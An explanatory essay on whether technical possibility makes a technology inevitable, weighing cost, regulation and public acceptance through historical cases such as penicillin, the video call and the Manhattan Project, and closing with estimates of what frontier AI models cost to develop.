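# From technically possible to widely used: what cost, law and public acceptance do to new technologies and to AI

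## What "technically possible" means and why some think it is enough

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course and society adapts to it. In its simplest form, it holds that once people know how to build something, somebody will build it and everyone else will end up living with it. Most historians and sociologists of technology reject this, but many executives, investors and politicians talk as though it were obviously true, lately mostly about artificial intelligence (AI).

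Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, expressed this view when he told a New York Times reporter that "Technology happens because it is possible." They were at dinner in the summer of 2019, days after Microsoft had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The reporter, Metz (2023), published the remark four years later in *The ChatGPT King Isn't Worried, but He Knows You Might Be* and explained that Altman was paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. According to the profile, Altman also compared OpenAI at that dinner with the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. The profile, which the NZ Herald (2023) reprinted, does not give Oppenheimer's own words.

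### What Oppenheimer said

Altman's paraphrase could come from either of two passages. The one closer in wording appears on the quotation site Today in Science History, and Richard Rhodes used it as an epigraph in his 1986 history of the bomb. In it, Oppenheimer says the deep things in science "are found because it was possible to find them", not because they are useful. His claim is about discovery. Nuclear fission could be discovered without anyone buying it, licensing it or agreeing to live next door to it, but a nuclear power station needs all three. Altman's version replaces "the deep things in science" with "technology", which makes the claim much broader.

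The other candidate, whose argument is closer, is a speech Oppenheimer gave to the Association of Los Alamos Scientists on 2 November 1945, shortly after resigning as director. The laboratory published it in 2023 as *Farewell, Los Alamos*. Oppenheimer went through the reasons his colleagues had given for joining the project. They had feared that the enemy would get the bomb first. Some were curious or wanted adventure, and others thought that the world ought to know what was possible and deal with it. He said he had probably used all of these arguments himself, but that the real reason was "an organic necessity", because "if you are a scientist, you cannot stop such a thing."

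The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, introducing its excerpts from *Oppenheimer's Farewell Speech*, reads this passage as a defence of the bomb as inevitable. That reading fits the passage better than it fits the whole speech. Oppenheimer was describing what motivates scientists, and his tone changed when he turned to what nations would do next. He said atomic weapons "will be universal if people wish to make them universal", and the last of his four proposals for an interim agreement between nations was that they make no bombs. He seems to have thought that nobody could stop the discovery but that people could choose whether to use it.

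He was even more careful about nuclear electricity. Two weeks later, in an address published as *Atomic Weapons* (Oppenheimer, 1946), he called the technical feasibility of reactor power "nearly certain" and said history showed that such possibilities "will in time be found of value". The following May, in a Pittsburgh lecture that opens *The Open Mind* (Oppenheimer, 1955), he said that no one knew how profitable such power would be or how long technical problems might delay it. The two statements are compatible, because he was confident that reactors would work and eventually matter but did not claim to know when or at what cost.

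### Four questions

In this sentence, Altman gives one answer to four questions: whether people can build a technology, whether it is worth its cost, whether the authorities allow it, and whether people want it.

A system is technically possible if someone could build one that does the job with known methods, whatever it costs. It is economically viable if its full cost is lower than its value to whoever would pay for it. Whether it is allowed and whether people want it are separate questions. The same product can meet some of these four conditions but not others, and each can change at a different time.

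The history of the video call illustrates all four. Video calling was shown to be technically possible in April 1927, when engineers at Bell Laboratories sent live pictures of Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, over telephone wires from Washington to New York while he spoke. In 1970 the telephone company AT&T began selling a video telephone service, Picturephone, to businesses in Pittsburgh at $160 a month, but it never had more than about 500 subscribers. Few customers thought it was worth the price, especially since a video telephone is useless until the people you want to call have one too. Many also saw no reason to show their faces on an ordinary call. By the 2010s video calls cost almost nothing extra, because callers already owned a phone with a camera and paid for an internet connection. Even then, the United Arab Emirates blocked calling on WhatsApp and FaceTime for years,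 so residents who had the equipment and wanted to use it could not lawfully do so. Attitudes changed most abruptly in 2020, when the pandemic closed offices and schools.

Prospect's *An AI-enabled world isn't inevitable* (2025) complains that when people hear that AI can do something, they conclude that it is inevitable and never ask whether it is desirable. The columnist accepts that the systems are capable, and had just used Google's Gemini to write a program in about a tenth of the time it would have taken him alone. But he argues that the costs include electricity, emissions and lost jobs as well as money, and that nobody has the data to add them up.

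Economists since Joseph Schumpeter have split the path from idea to wide use into three stages. Invention shows that a thing can work. Innovation turns it into a product that people can use. Diffusion is the product's spread through firms, households and countries. Deployment means putting a working system to real use rather than demonstrating it, and it marks the end of innovation and the start of diffusion. The video call was invented in the 1920s and the first serious commercial product appeared in 1970, but video calling did not spread widely until this century.

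The stages need not move at the same speed, because different people control them. A single well-funded laboratory can invent something, but making it reliable and cheap takes manufacturers, suppliers and repeated failure, and diffusion takes millions of separate decisions by people with other priorities. A jump in what a laboratory can demonstrate is therefore evidence about invention, with some bearing on innovation and rather little on how soon a hospital or a tax office will work differently. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their case for slow change from AI on a similar division into stages.

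### Versions of the deterministic claim

Serious defenders of determinism have not all defended the same thing, and some of them attach conditions that the slogan drops.

The economist Robert Heilbroner gave the classic statement of technological determinism in his 1967 essay *Do Machines Make History?* He argued that technology advances along a more or less fixed sequence, and that the technology of an age shapes its society, above all the make-up of its workforce and the way it organises work. He offered three kinds of evidence for the fixed sequence: inventors often arrive at the same thing independently and at about the same time, hardly anyone leaps far ahead of the state of the art, and people can roughly foresee the next steps. He thought the stock of knowledge and the industrial skill available at the time keep technology to this sequence. He then narrowed the claim, arguing that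 technology drives history most strongly in periods when capitalism has released the forces of technical change and institutions for steering them are still weak. Determinism therefore depends on certain institutions, which people could in principle change.

The "technological imperative" is blunter: what can be done will be done. Some versions slip from "will" to "should". The mechanism, where anyone supplies one, is usually the pull of the problem on the people who work on it. Oppenheimer is again the standard witness. In 1949 he had advised against a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb; at his security hearing in 1954 he said that the design of 1951 was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". As an account of why researchers start work and find it hard to stop, this is persuasive. It does not explain why strangers should pay for the result, and for most products strangers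 have to. (The hydrogen bomb had a government as its only customer.)

A recent and much stronger version comes from effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement that wants AI development to go as fast as possible. Obsolete, journalist Garrison Lovely's newsletter, quotes the movement's manifesto on the engine of progress: "This engine cannot be stopped." The manifesto bases this claim on the second law of thermodynamics. Lovely answers that technology comes from deliberate human choices made under powerful pressures, and that people have shaped those pressures before. The second law applies equally to Picturephone and the smartphone, so nobody can use it to predict which of the two will sell.

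The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more careful claim, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture doesn't specify which devices will provide these capabilities, or when. Both omissions make it more plausible but also harder to test, since a capability still missing today may turn up later. A ban in one country would not count against the conjecture, because efforts would continue elsewhere, but a lasting worldwide refusal to pursue one capability while the rest of science carried on would. The argument therefore depends on whether such a refusal could last for a very long time.

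The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed competition as the missing mechanism in his 2015 article, *On Technological Determinism*. In his account, states and firms differ in the technologies they adopt and in how they organise themselves around them, and some of these choices bring military or economic strength. Groups that decline them lose wars, territory or customers, or see what is happening and copy their rivals. Eventually, the remaining groups are those that adopted, whatever their members would have preferred. Dafoe expects this effect over long periods, at the scale of whole societies, and where rivalry is intense. The AI company Mechanize has since made a related argument that full automation of work is inevitable, while the researcher Katja Grace has disputed such claims of inevitability.

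Dafoe's account is the strongest of these because it could be proved wrong. It predicts the spread of technologies that give their users an advantage over rivals, a much smaller set than all possible technologies. If a technology gives no such advantage, or if rivals are few and can watch one another, people should be able to reject it.

The opposing view is that social groups shape technology. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker set it out in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), with the bicycle as their main case. In the 1870s and 1880s the leading design was the high-wheeler. Athletic young men saw it as fast and daring, while women, whose clothing made it nearly impossible to ride, and older men saw it as dangerous. Pinch and Bijker argue that there was no neutral test of which bicycle "worked", because the groups wanted it to do different things. The air tyre was first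 meant to reduce vibration, and sporting cyclists, who did not mind vibration, thought it ridiculous until riders won races on it. Makers and riders settled on the low-wheeled, chain-driven bicycle, which now looks like the obvious design, only after arguments like these.

Dafoe's view conflicts with Pinch and Bijker's less than it seems to, because they look at different scales. By 1870 it may have been close to certain that some cheap machine would let people travel faster under their own power, but not that it would have two equal wheels and air tyres. "Inevitable" can mean that people will use a technology eventually, that they will use it soon, or that they will use it in one particular form, and each claim needs its own evidence. For example, someone who said in 1927 that people would one day talk by video was right, but someone who said in 1970 that it would happen within the decade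 was wrong, as was anyone who expected it to require a special desk set rented from the telephone company.

Arguments from competition mostly support the claim that a technology will eventually be used. Costs, laws and the slow reorganisation of work mainly affect when it is used, and the preferences of users and other groups strongly affect what form it takes. Most practical decisions about AI depend on timing. For example, a company that borrows to build data centres can go bankrupt if demand arrives later than it expected, even if it was right about eventual use.

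### How readings of history shape forecasts about AI

The versions above are largely interpretations of the past, and people carry them into arguments about AI, sometimes without noticing. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), by two political scientists at Georgetown University, concludes that the main disputes about AI's future are philosophical disagreements about how technology changes over time, more than disagreements about the systems themselves. It focuses on the dispute over whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks, will transform society at all, for good or ill.

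They sort the participants into "transformationalists" and "skeptics", each with a strong and a weak wing. Strong transformationalists hold that the change is inevitable. Their view goes back to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1983 that a runaway acceleration of technology was certain, even though the process that would bring it about was unpredictable and "not important". Ten years later he added a social mechanism, the desire to get ahead of rivals, which is close to Dafoe's. Weak transformationalists, including Bostrom, think the change is probable. Weak skeptics also forecast the long run but use different curves, and strong skeptics think nobody can usefully forecast that far ahead.

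Little of this is specific to AI, as a disagreement between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis shows. Both accept that a single technology grows fast and then levels off, in an S-shaped curve. Kurzweil believes that each technology is followed by one that grows faster, so the total keeps growing exponentially. Modis believes that the total levels off too. While the curve is still rising, the same data fit both views. One of Modis's own forecasts is a reason for caution about his view. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent, but Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92 per cent and still growing.

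Surveys of experts have the same problem. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on polls of researchers, concluding that human-level machine intelligence was likely by mid-century. But 31 per cent of those invited answered the more recent survey, and about 68 per cent of respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run. Fisher and Severini suspect that the polls reflected the movement's own assumptions, which Bostrom then treated as data. They cannot show this, and small, self-selected samples can still give the right answer by luck.

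Their study interprets texts. They did not measure how much of the disagreement would disappear if everyone agreed on the technical facts, and they probably overstate how far the underlying questions are beyond scientific proof. Whether a machine could truly be intelligent may be beyond proof, but this is less true of whether innovation is speeding up or slowing down. They themselves cite an estimate, from a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, that research productivity halves about every 13 years. There are also historical records of how long earlier technologies took to spread and what held them up.

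Beliefs about inevitability also affect what gets built. Fisher and Severini note that anyone convinced that AGI is coming has a reason to race to build it. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) finds a deterministic view of technology even among politicians who want to restrain AI, such as Senator Bernie Sanders, and traces the pattern of warnings and races to 1939. That August, Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium was almost certainly achievable, that bombs might follow, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines. The letter helped start the American project to build a bomb before Germany, which never made a sustained effort to build one.

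## What it takes to make a possible technology work: money, working lives and deaths

The physics behind Einstein's letter had cost very little. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, using apparatus that fitted on a few tables in Berlin, found that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. Turning that finding into a weapon cost the United States about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, according to *Atomic Audit*, the Brookings Institution's 1998 history of American nuclear spending. Only about 4 per cent of the money went to Oppenheimer's laboratory at Los Alamos, while more than 80 per cent went to the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, that made enriched uranium and plutonium. The US Army's official history puts the workforce of the Manhattan Project at about 129,000 at its peak in June 1944, roughly two-thirds of them construction workers.

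Few projects have costs as lopsided as that, but a proof of principle usually costs much less than the product that follows. The product has to work every day for people who don't understand it, not just once with experts supervising. Some of the extra cost comes from physics. A small flask of fermenting liquid loses its heat through the glass, but a tank ten times as wide and tall has a thousand times the volume and only a hundred times the surface, so it overheats without a cooling system. Testing is expensive too, because rare faults take a long time to find. To be 95 per cent confident that a device fails less than once in 1,000 uses, engineers need about 3,000 uses in a row without a failure. Most attempts also fail before they become products, and their funders have to recover that money from the few that succeed.

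### Penicillin

In September 1928 the London bacteriologist Alexander Fleming returned from holiday to find that a mould had contaminated one of his culture dishes and killed the bacteria around it. He set two assistants to isolate the active substance, but it was so unstable that they produced only crude solutions. The biochemist Harold Raistrick also failed to purify it. According to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*, Fleming's 1929 paper mentioned medical treatment only in passing, and the substance looked most useful for separating one kind of bacterium from another in the laboratory. By the early 1930s most researchers had lost interest in drugs that kill bacteria inside the body. *The Discovery of Penicillin* (Gaynes, 2017) credits the sulfa drugs, which reached the market later in the decade, with reviving that interest.

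Serious development of penicillin began at Oxford in 1939, under the pathologist Howard Florey and the biochemist Ernst Chain. Britain's Medical Research Council gave them £250 to start and £400 a year, and the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, added $5,000 a year. Their colleague Norman Heatley worked out how to extract the drug. Penicillin moves from water into a solvent when the mixture is acid, and he found that it moves back into alkaline water. On 25 May 1940 Florey infected eight mice with deadly streptococci and gave four of them penicillin. The four untreated mice were dead by half past three the next morning.

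The mice in that experiment got doses of 5 or 10 milligrams. A person weighs about 3,000 times as much as a mouse, so the team turned the laboratory into a small factory and grew mould in bedpans and milk churns. In February 1941 they treated Albert Alexander, an Oxford policeman with a spreading infection of the face. He began to improve within a day. The team recovered penicillin from his urine to inject again, but the supply still ran out, and he died in March.

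British firms were busy with war work, so Florey and Heatley flew to the United States that summer and took the problem to a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois. Its staff soon found that corn-steep liquor, a by-product of milling corn, raised the yield tenfold. The Oxford mould made useful amounts of penicillin only on the surface of a liquid, so output depended on how many trays and flasks a factory could hold. The Peoria staff tested moulds from around the world for a strain that would grow throughout a deep tank, and found the best one on a cantaloupe from a local market. It made six times as much penicillin as Fleming's mould, according to Gaynes, and other laboratories improved it further with X-rays and ultraviolet light.

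Growing the mould in tanks created new problems. The mould needs air, but air made the corn liquor foam until Squibb, a drug company, found an additive that stopped it. The tanks also needed new cooling and mixing equipment, and purification could destroy two-thirds of the penicillin. John L. Smith of Pfizer complained that the mould was "as temperamental as an opera singer". His company did have experience with a different mould, which it had used to make citric acid since 1919, as *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History* recounts. On 1 March 1944 Pfizer opened the first full-scale tank plant, in a converted ice factory in Brooklyn. American output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944 and more than 6,800 billion in 1945.

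Gaynes writes that there was enough penicillin for the Allied forces by September 1943. This seems too early, because one course of treatment took about a million units, and all the American output of 1943 would have treated only about 21,000 people. The National Library of Medicine's *Making Yellow Magic* gives 1944, which fits the production figures better.

Most of the money came at this last stage. The American government built six penicillin plants for $7.6 million, and companies built another sixteen for $22.6 million, much of which they could write off against tax in five years instead of twelve or more. Together, the plants cost about a thousand times the grants with which Oxford had started, though those grants didn't cover the salaries and buildings that the university already paid for. The companies had been wary, partly because a chemist might find a way to synthesise penicillin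 and make their fermentation tanks worthless. The government took on much of this risk. Its War Production Board considered more than 175 firms, chose 21, gave them priority for building materials and controlled where all the penicillin went.

After the war the congressman Clarence Cannon remarked that penicillin hadn't cost money to discover, which was nearly true. Florey told him that getting it into production had taken more than $8 million of federal money, besides what the companies spent. Mary Lasker, a campaigner for medical research, told the story from memory in an oral history at Columbia University Libraries (2006), but Florey's figure is close to the cost of the government's plants.

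### Working lives

A project also takes up years of people's working lives, which they could have spent on something else. Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society estimated in a 2022 paper that Apollo, the American programme that landed people on the Moon, cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $257 billion in 2020 dollars. NASA and its contractors employed about 411,000 people in 1965, the peak year, according to the agency's historical statistics, though not all of them worked on Apollo. When President Kennedy set the goal in 1961, engineers knew of no law of nature that ruled out a Moon landing, but achieving one still took eight years. In January 1967 a fire during a launch rehearsal killed three astronauts, and NASA did not fly another crew for more than a year and a half.

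### Deaths

Far more people died building the Panama Canal. A French company began digging in the early 1880s and collapsed in 1889. By then perhaps 22,000 of its workers had died, mostly of yellow fever and malaria. The exact number is unknown because the company mainly recorded deaths in its hospitals. Nobody there knew that mosquitoes carried both diseases. Doctors did know by 1904, when the United States took over and drained or oiled the places where mosquitoes bred. Even so, hospitals recorded 5,609 deaths from disease and accidents between then and the canal's opening in 1914. Some 4,500 of the dead were West Indian labourers, who had no say in whether the canal was worth building.

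Aviation engineers have often learned from fatal crashes what their tests had missed. The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. Two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean in early 1954, killing 56 people. Government engineers then put the fuselage of another Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure to simulate flights. It burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, including its real ones, because the metal had cracked from fatigue near the corner of an opening. De Havilland had tested for fatigue, but on a section of fuselage that earlier, harsher tests had accidentally strengthened. The redesigned Comet returned in October 1958. Boeing's 707, whose designers had learned from the Comet crashes, entered service the same month and took most of the market.

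Delay also causes deaths, which are harder to count because nobody can say who would have lived. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, uses penicillin, which sat idle from 1928 to 1939, as evidence that the economic pressure to develop a technology is weaker than people suppose. She says that in 1930 bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year, or around 250 per 100,000, but cites no source. In a 1999 study of American death records, Gregory Armstrong and colleagues found that infectious diseases of all kinds killed 797 people per 100,000 in 1900 and 283 in 1937, so 250 for bacteria alone in 1930 is plausible.

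However, penicillin could not have saved all of these people. Tuberculosis, which penicillin does not cure, killed about 71 per 100,000 in 1930. Pneumonia and influenza together killed about 100 per 100,000, and some of those deaths were viral. By a rough count from the official death rates, the diseases that penicillin treats killed perhaps half Grace's figure, or around 150,000 people a year. An earlier start might also have achieved less than the Oxford team did, because the team relied on purification methods that were new in 1939. Still, a small group with modest grants managed in two years what almost nobody had seriously attempted in the previous ten, so a weaker version of Grace's argument holds.

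Although the Comet's builders needed to do more testing, patients waiting for a drug that works would benefit from less. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that covid-19 vaccination prevented 14.4 million covid deaths in its first year, so even a delay of a few weeks would probably have led to a great many more deaths. Their estimate comes from a model of how the disease would have spread without vaccines, which depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved.

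### What failed drugs add to the bill

Failure is best measured in drug development, because companies need permission to test drugs on people and regulators record which ones they approve. A candidate drug goes through small trials for safety, then trials for an effect, then large trials against a placebo or an existing treatment. In a 2016 paper, the economists Joseph DiMasi, Henry Grabowski and Ronald Hansen estimated that about 12 per cent of drugs entering human trials win American approval. Chi Heem Wong, Kien Wei Siah and Andrew Lo (2019) found 13.8 per cent in a much larger set of trials, but only 3.4 per cent for cancer drugs. An industry analysis of the years 2011 to 2020 found 7.9 per cent. These overall rates mean that for each drug approved, about six to twelve others fail after human testing has begun.

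Estimates of the cost per approved drug differ more. DiMasi and colleagues estimated $2.6 billion in 2013 dollars. In 2020, Olivier Wouters, Martin McKee and Jeroen Luyten estimated a median of $985 million and a mean of $1.3 billion in 2018 dollars. Both teams included the cost of failures and the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited, at 10.5 per cent a year. At that rate, $100 million spent ten years before approval counts as about $271 million. Without that return, the DiMasi estimate would be about $1.4 billion.

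Most of the difference seems to come from which drugs the two teams studied. DiMasi's team used confidential figures for 106 drugs from ten companies, which outsiders cannot check, and his research centre at Tufts University took money from the industry. Wouters's team used public accounts, but found usable figures for only 63 of the 355 drugs that American regulators approved between 2009 and 2018. Many of the 63 came from smaller firms, where spending is easier to trace to a particular drug. Comparing DiMasi's mean with Wouters's median exaggerates the gap, because a few very expensive drugs pull up a mean, but DiMasi's mean is still about twice Wouters's.

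### The expensive early units

Spending doesn't end with the first working product, since early units usually cost much more than later ones. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20 per cent each time total output doubled. The usual formula for this learning curve is

cost of the nth unit = C1 × n^(−b)

where C1 is the cost of the first unit and b sets how steeply the cost falls. A fall of 20 per cent per doubling means that 2^(−b) = 0.8, so b is about 0.32. If the first unit costs $1,000, the second costs $800, the fourth $640 and the eighth $512. The thousandth costs about $108.

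Suppose customers can already buy something just as good for $200. The new product does not become cheaper than that until the 149th unit. The first 148 cost about $42,800 to make and bring in $29,600 at $200 each, so somebody has to cover a loss of about $13,200. If the cost fell by 10 per cent per doubling instead of 20, the maker would have to build almost 40,000 units first, and the loss would be about $1.4 million, more than a hundred times as much. A small error in estimating the learning rate can therefore ruin a business plan.

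Solar panels are the standard evidence for the curve. Our World in Data, a research group based in Oxford, puts the price of panels at $106 per watt in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, both in 2019 dollars. The price fell by about 20 per cent with each doubling of total installed capacity. Few people would have paid the early prices for ordinary electricity. The first important buyers were space agencies, because a satellite has few other sources of power and costs so much that the price of its panels hardly matters. Owners of remote telephone relays and offshore platforms followed. From 2000 Germany guaranteed anyone who installed panels a price well above the market rate for their electricity, and other electricity customers paid for it through their bills.

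Penicillin became cheaper even faster. Its price fell from $20 per 100,000 units in 1943 to less than ten cents in 1949, according to the American Chemical Society, while annual American output grew more than 6,000-fold. The price therefore fell by about a third with each doubling of annual output. The comparison is loose, because the curve should be based on total output to date, and the government's price in 1943 was below what the drug cost to make.

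The curve also shows only a correlation between cost and output. Making more of something may make it cheaper, but lower prices also lead people to buy more. François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer tried to separate these effects in a 2022 study of American military production in the Second World War, when the government ordered what it needed with little regard to price. They attributed roughly half the fall in costs to experience and half to improvements that would have come with time anyway. So buying early does help, but perhaps less than a simple reading of the curve suggests. Some technologies don't follow the curve at all. Arnulf Grubler found in 2010 that French nuclear reactors became more expensive as the country built more of them.

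### The gap between grants and customers

Research grants usually stop once a technology works, but customers usually wait until it is reliable and cheap. In between, a company needs money for pilot plants, certification and early units that it sells at a loss.

Many energy technologies go on sale but hardly anyone adopts them. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy, tracks 640 technologies. According to its report *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026), about 115 are at this stage, and almost 80 of these had been on sale for more than five years. About 40 per cent of the designs still in development have moved up at least one stage since 2020, compared with only 20 per cent of those already on sale in 2020. The stages may not be equally hard, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable, but the IEA's analysts conclude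 that engineers are developing products faster than companies and households can adopt them. They add that costs fall fastest once customers are buying, and that start-ups dependent on venture capital cannot wait years for this to happen.

*The long road to clean energy innovation* (Axios, 2020) summarises an earlier IEA analysis, which estimated that technologies such as long-haul electric lorries would take between 18 and more than 100 years to get from a first prototype to 1 per cent of the market in the first country to adopt them. A country can also be good at research and still fail to commercialise it. *Europe is strong in energy research but needs to improve commercialisation* (Pacheco, 2026) reports the IEA's warning that Europe risks becoming a research hub for competitors who do the manufacturing.

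### Who pays, and for how long

All this is good evidence that a technology needs more than technical possibility to arrive. Somebody has to pay for the factories, the failures and the early units, often long before there is any profit. High cost means that a technology needs a sponsor, but one may still come forward. In 1938 an economist could have shown that no company would ever spend $2 billion on an atomic bomb, but the US government spent it because it feared that Germany would build one first.

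Wartime governments can coordinate work and compel companies to cooperate, as well as pay. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, the American agency that ran early work on both penicillin and fission, spent more than $536 million through over 2,500 contracts, according to *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022). Before 1940 the federal government had paid for little outside research except in agriculture. James Conant, one of the agency's leaders, said its basic problem was connecting the laboratory, the pilot plant and the factory with each other and with the battlefront. Gross and Sampat think the approach suits urgent crises and warn against copying it everywhere. According to *Technology transfer, intellectual property, and the fight for the soul of WHO*, the government also made companies license their penicillin patents to it, which would have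 been much harder in peacetime.

When one sponsor fails, another can still succeed. The United States bought the bankrupt French company's diggings and equipment in Panama for $40 million and finished the canal. But sponsors can also withdraw. NASA cancelled its last three planned Moon landings in 1970 as its budget shrank, and nobody has walked on the Moon since December 1972. Drug companies began to abandon antibiotics in the late 1970s for more profitable medicines, according to *Reinventing the antimicrobial pipeline in response to the global crisis*. Gaynes notes that these companies include some that had helped to develop penicillin. Patients take an antibiotic for days rather than years, and doctors try to hold new ones back to keep bacteria from becoming resistant, so even a very good drug may earn little.

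Famous cases also make success look more likely than it is, since most became famous because somebody eventually paid for them. Ideas that never found a sponsor leave few records, and the IEA's list of 115 unused technologies is a rare source of possible examples. Predicting whether an expensive technology will arrive therefore requires knowing who wants it badly enough to lose money on it and how long they can afford to. For AI, these have so far been mostly private investors and a few very large technology companies.

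## The cost of building frontier AI models

Investors pay for much more than the computer run that produces a finished model. Before that run, a company building a frontier model (one of the most capable general AI models of its time) spends months on experiments, data preparation and models it never releases. It also has to pay its researchers. Once the model is on sale, the company also pays for inference, the computing needed to answer each user's request.

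AI companies rarely publish these costs separately. Many of the public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that works them out from leaked accounts, technical details and, since early 2026, stock-market filings.

### What each part costs

The final training run is the easiest part to estimate, because its cost depends on how much calculation it needs, how fast the chips work and what they cost to rent. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

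cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves, usually between 15 and 35 per cent in the main stage of training. Suppose a run needs 2 × 10^25 operations, which is within Epoch's range for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and uses Nvidia chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. At 25 per cent utilisation, it takes about 22 million chip-hours and costs $45 million at $2 an hour. Halving the utilisation doubles the cost. Outsiders don't know the exact utilisation or price, so Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges.

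Epoch AI knew more about the computers used to train GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, than about the number of operations. Its information about the computers came partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. Its analysts assumed that training used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, with each chip costing $1.50 to $3 an hour. Values near the middle of these ranges give a total of roughly $400 million to $500 million.

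Epoch estimates the cost of OpenAI's experiments and unreleased models by subtracting the cost of released models' final training runs from total spending on training and research compute. In September 2024, OpenAI showed investors documents, later seen by journalists, that listed $3 billion for training compute that year and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch guessed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion and the total $5 billion. The final runs of released models came to about a tenth of that total. If OpenAI was spreading the research cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share about 8 per cent. The documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024.

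These breakdowns don't list data separately. Computing used to generate artificial training data counts as research compute, while licences and payments to people who label data presumably fall under other costs. The best detailed estimates of staff costs are older. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) studied four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that pay for research staff, including shares, made up 29 to 49 per cent of development costs, hardware 47 to 67 per cent, and energy 2 to 6 per cent.

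Epoch AI has also broken down the full budgets of MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. The Anthropic column is based on leaked projections.

| US$ million | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
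| Inference | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (includes other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |
| Total costs | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |

The inference figure for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, comes from its reported gross margin of 40 per cent, so serving customers cost the other 60 per cent of its $4.5 billion in revenue, or $2.7 billion. The $2.9 billion for staff is what remained after subtracting both kinds of compute from total costs.

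Anthropic's own accounts have since shown that Epoch's total was too low. *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times, gives operating expenses of $12.65 billion for 2025. Compute and infrastructure cost $7.33 billion, only 8 per cent more than Epoch estimated, but everything else cost about $5.3 billion, compared with an estimated $2.9 billion. Part of the gap probably comes from costs that the leaked loss figure left out, such as depreciation and perhaps shares given to employees.

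Research took most of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026 as well. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute in that period, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, while training, research and internal use cost at least $5.93 billion. Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, so its operating loss came mainly from developing new models.

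### How fast the costs have grown

Cottier and colleagues also measured how fast the cost of final training runs had grown, using 45 models that were each among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. Counting hardware wear and electricity, they found that the cost had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1). Pricing the same runs at cloud rental rates roughly doubled the estimates but gave a similar growth rate of 2.6. They expected the largest runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend continued.

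That finding is more than two years old, and Epoch's newest figures cover a company's whole compute bill. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put growth in November 2026 at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic's bill rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These rates include inference for a fast-growing number of customers, so they do not show that the cost of final training runs is also growing faster.

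### The cheaper path for followers

If most of the money is spent finding out what works, a company that learns this from someone else can skip much of the experimentation, as Boeing did by learning from the Comet. Repeating only OpenAI's final runs of 2024 would have cost about $500 million in compute instead of $5 billion. A real follower would save less than 90%, because it would need its own staff and would have to repeat some experiments to get its own systems working.

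Developers behind the frontier can learn from published papers, rumours and the leading models themselves. One way to learn from a model is distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose.

Denain and Wu reasoned that such companies should need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. The share was 9.6 per cent at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, so only MiniMax clearly fits the prediction. Without its Hailuo video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent, though that figure is too low because the total still includes the experiments behind Hailuo. Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion because they have data on only three companies, with wide margins of error.

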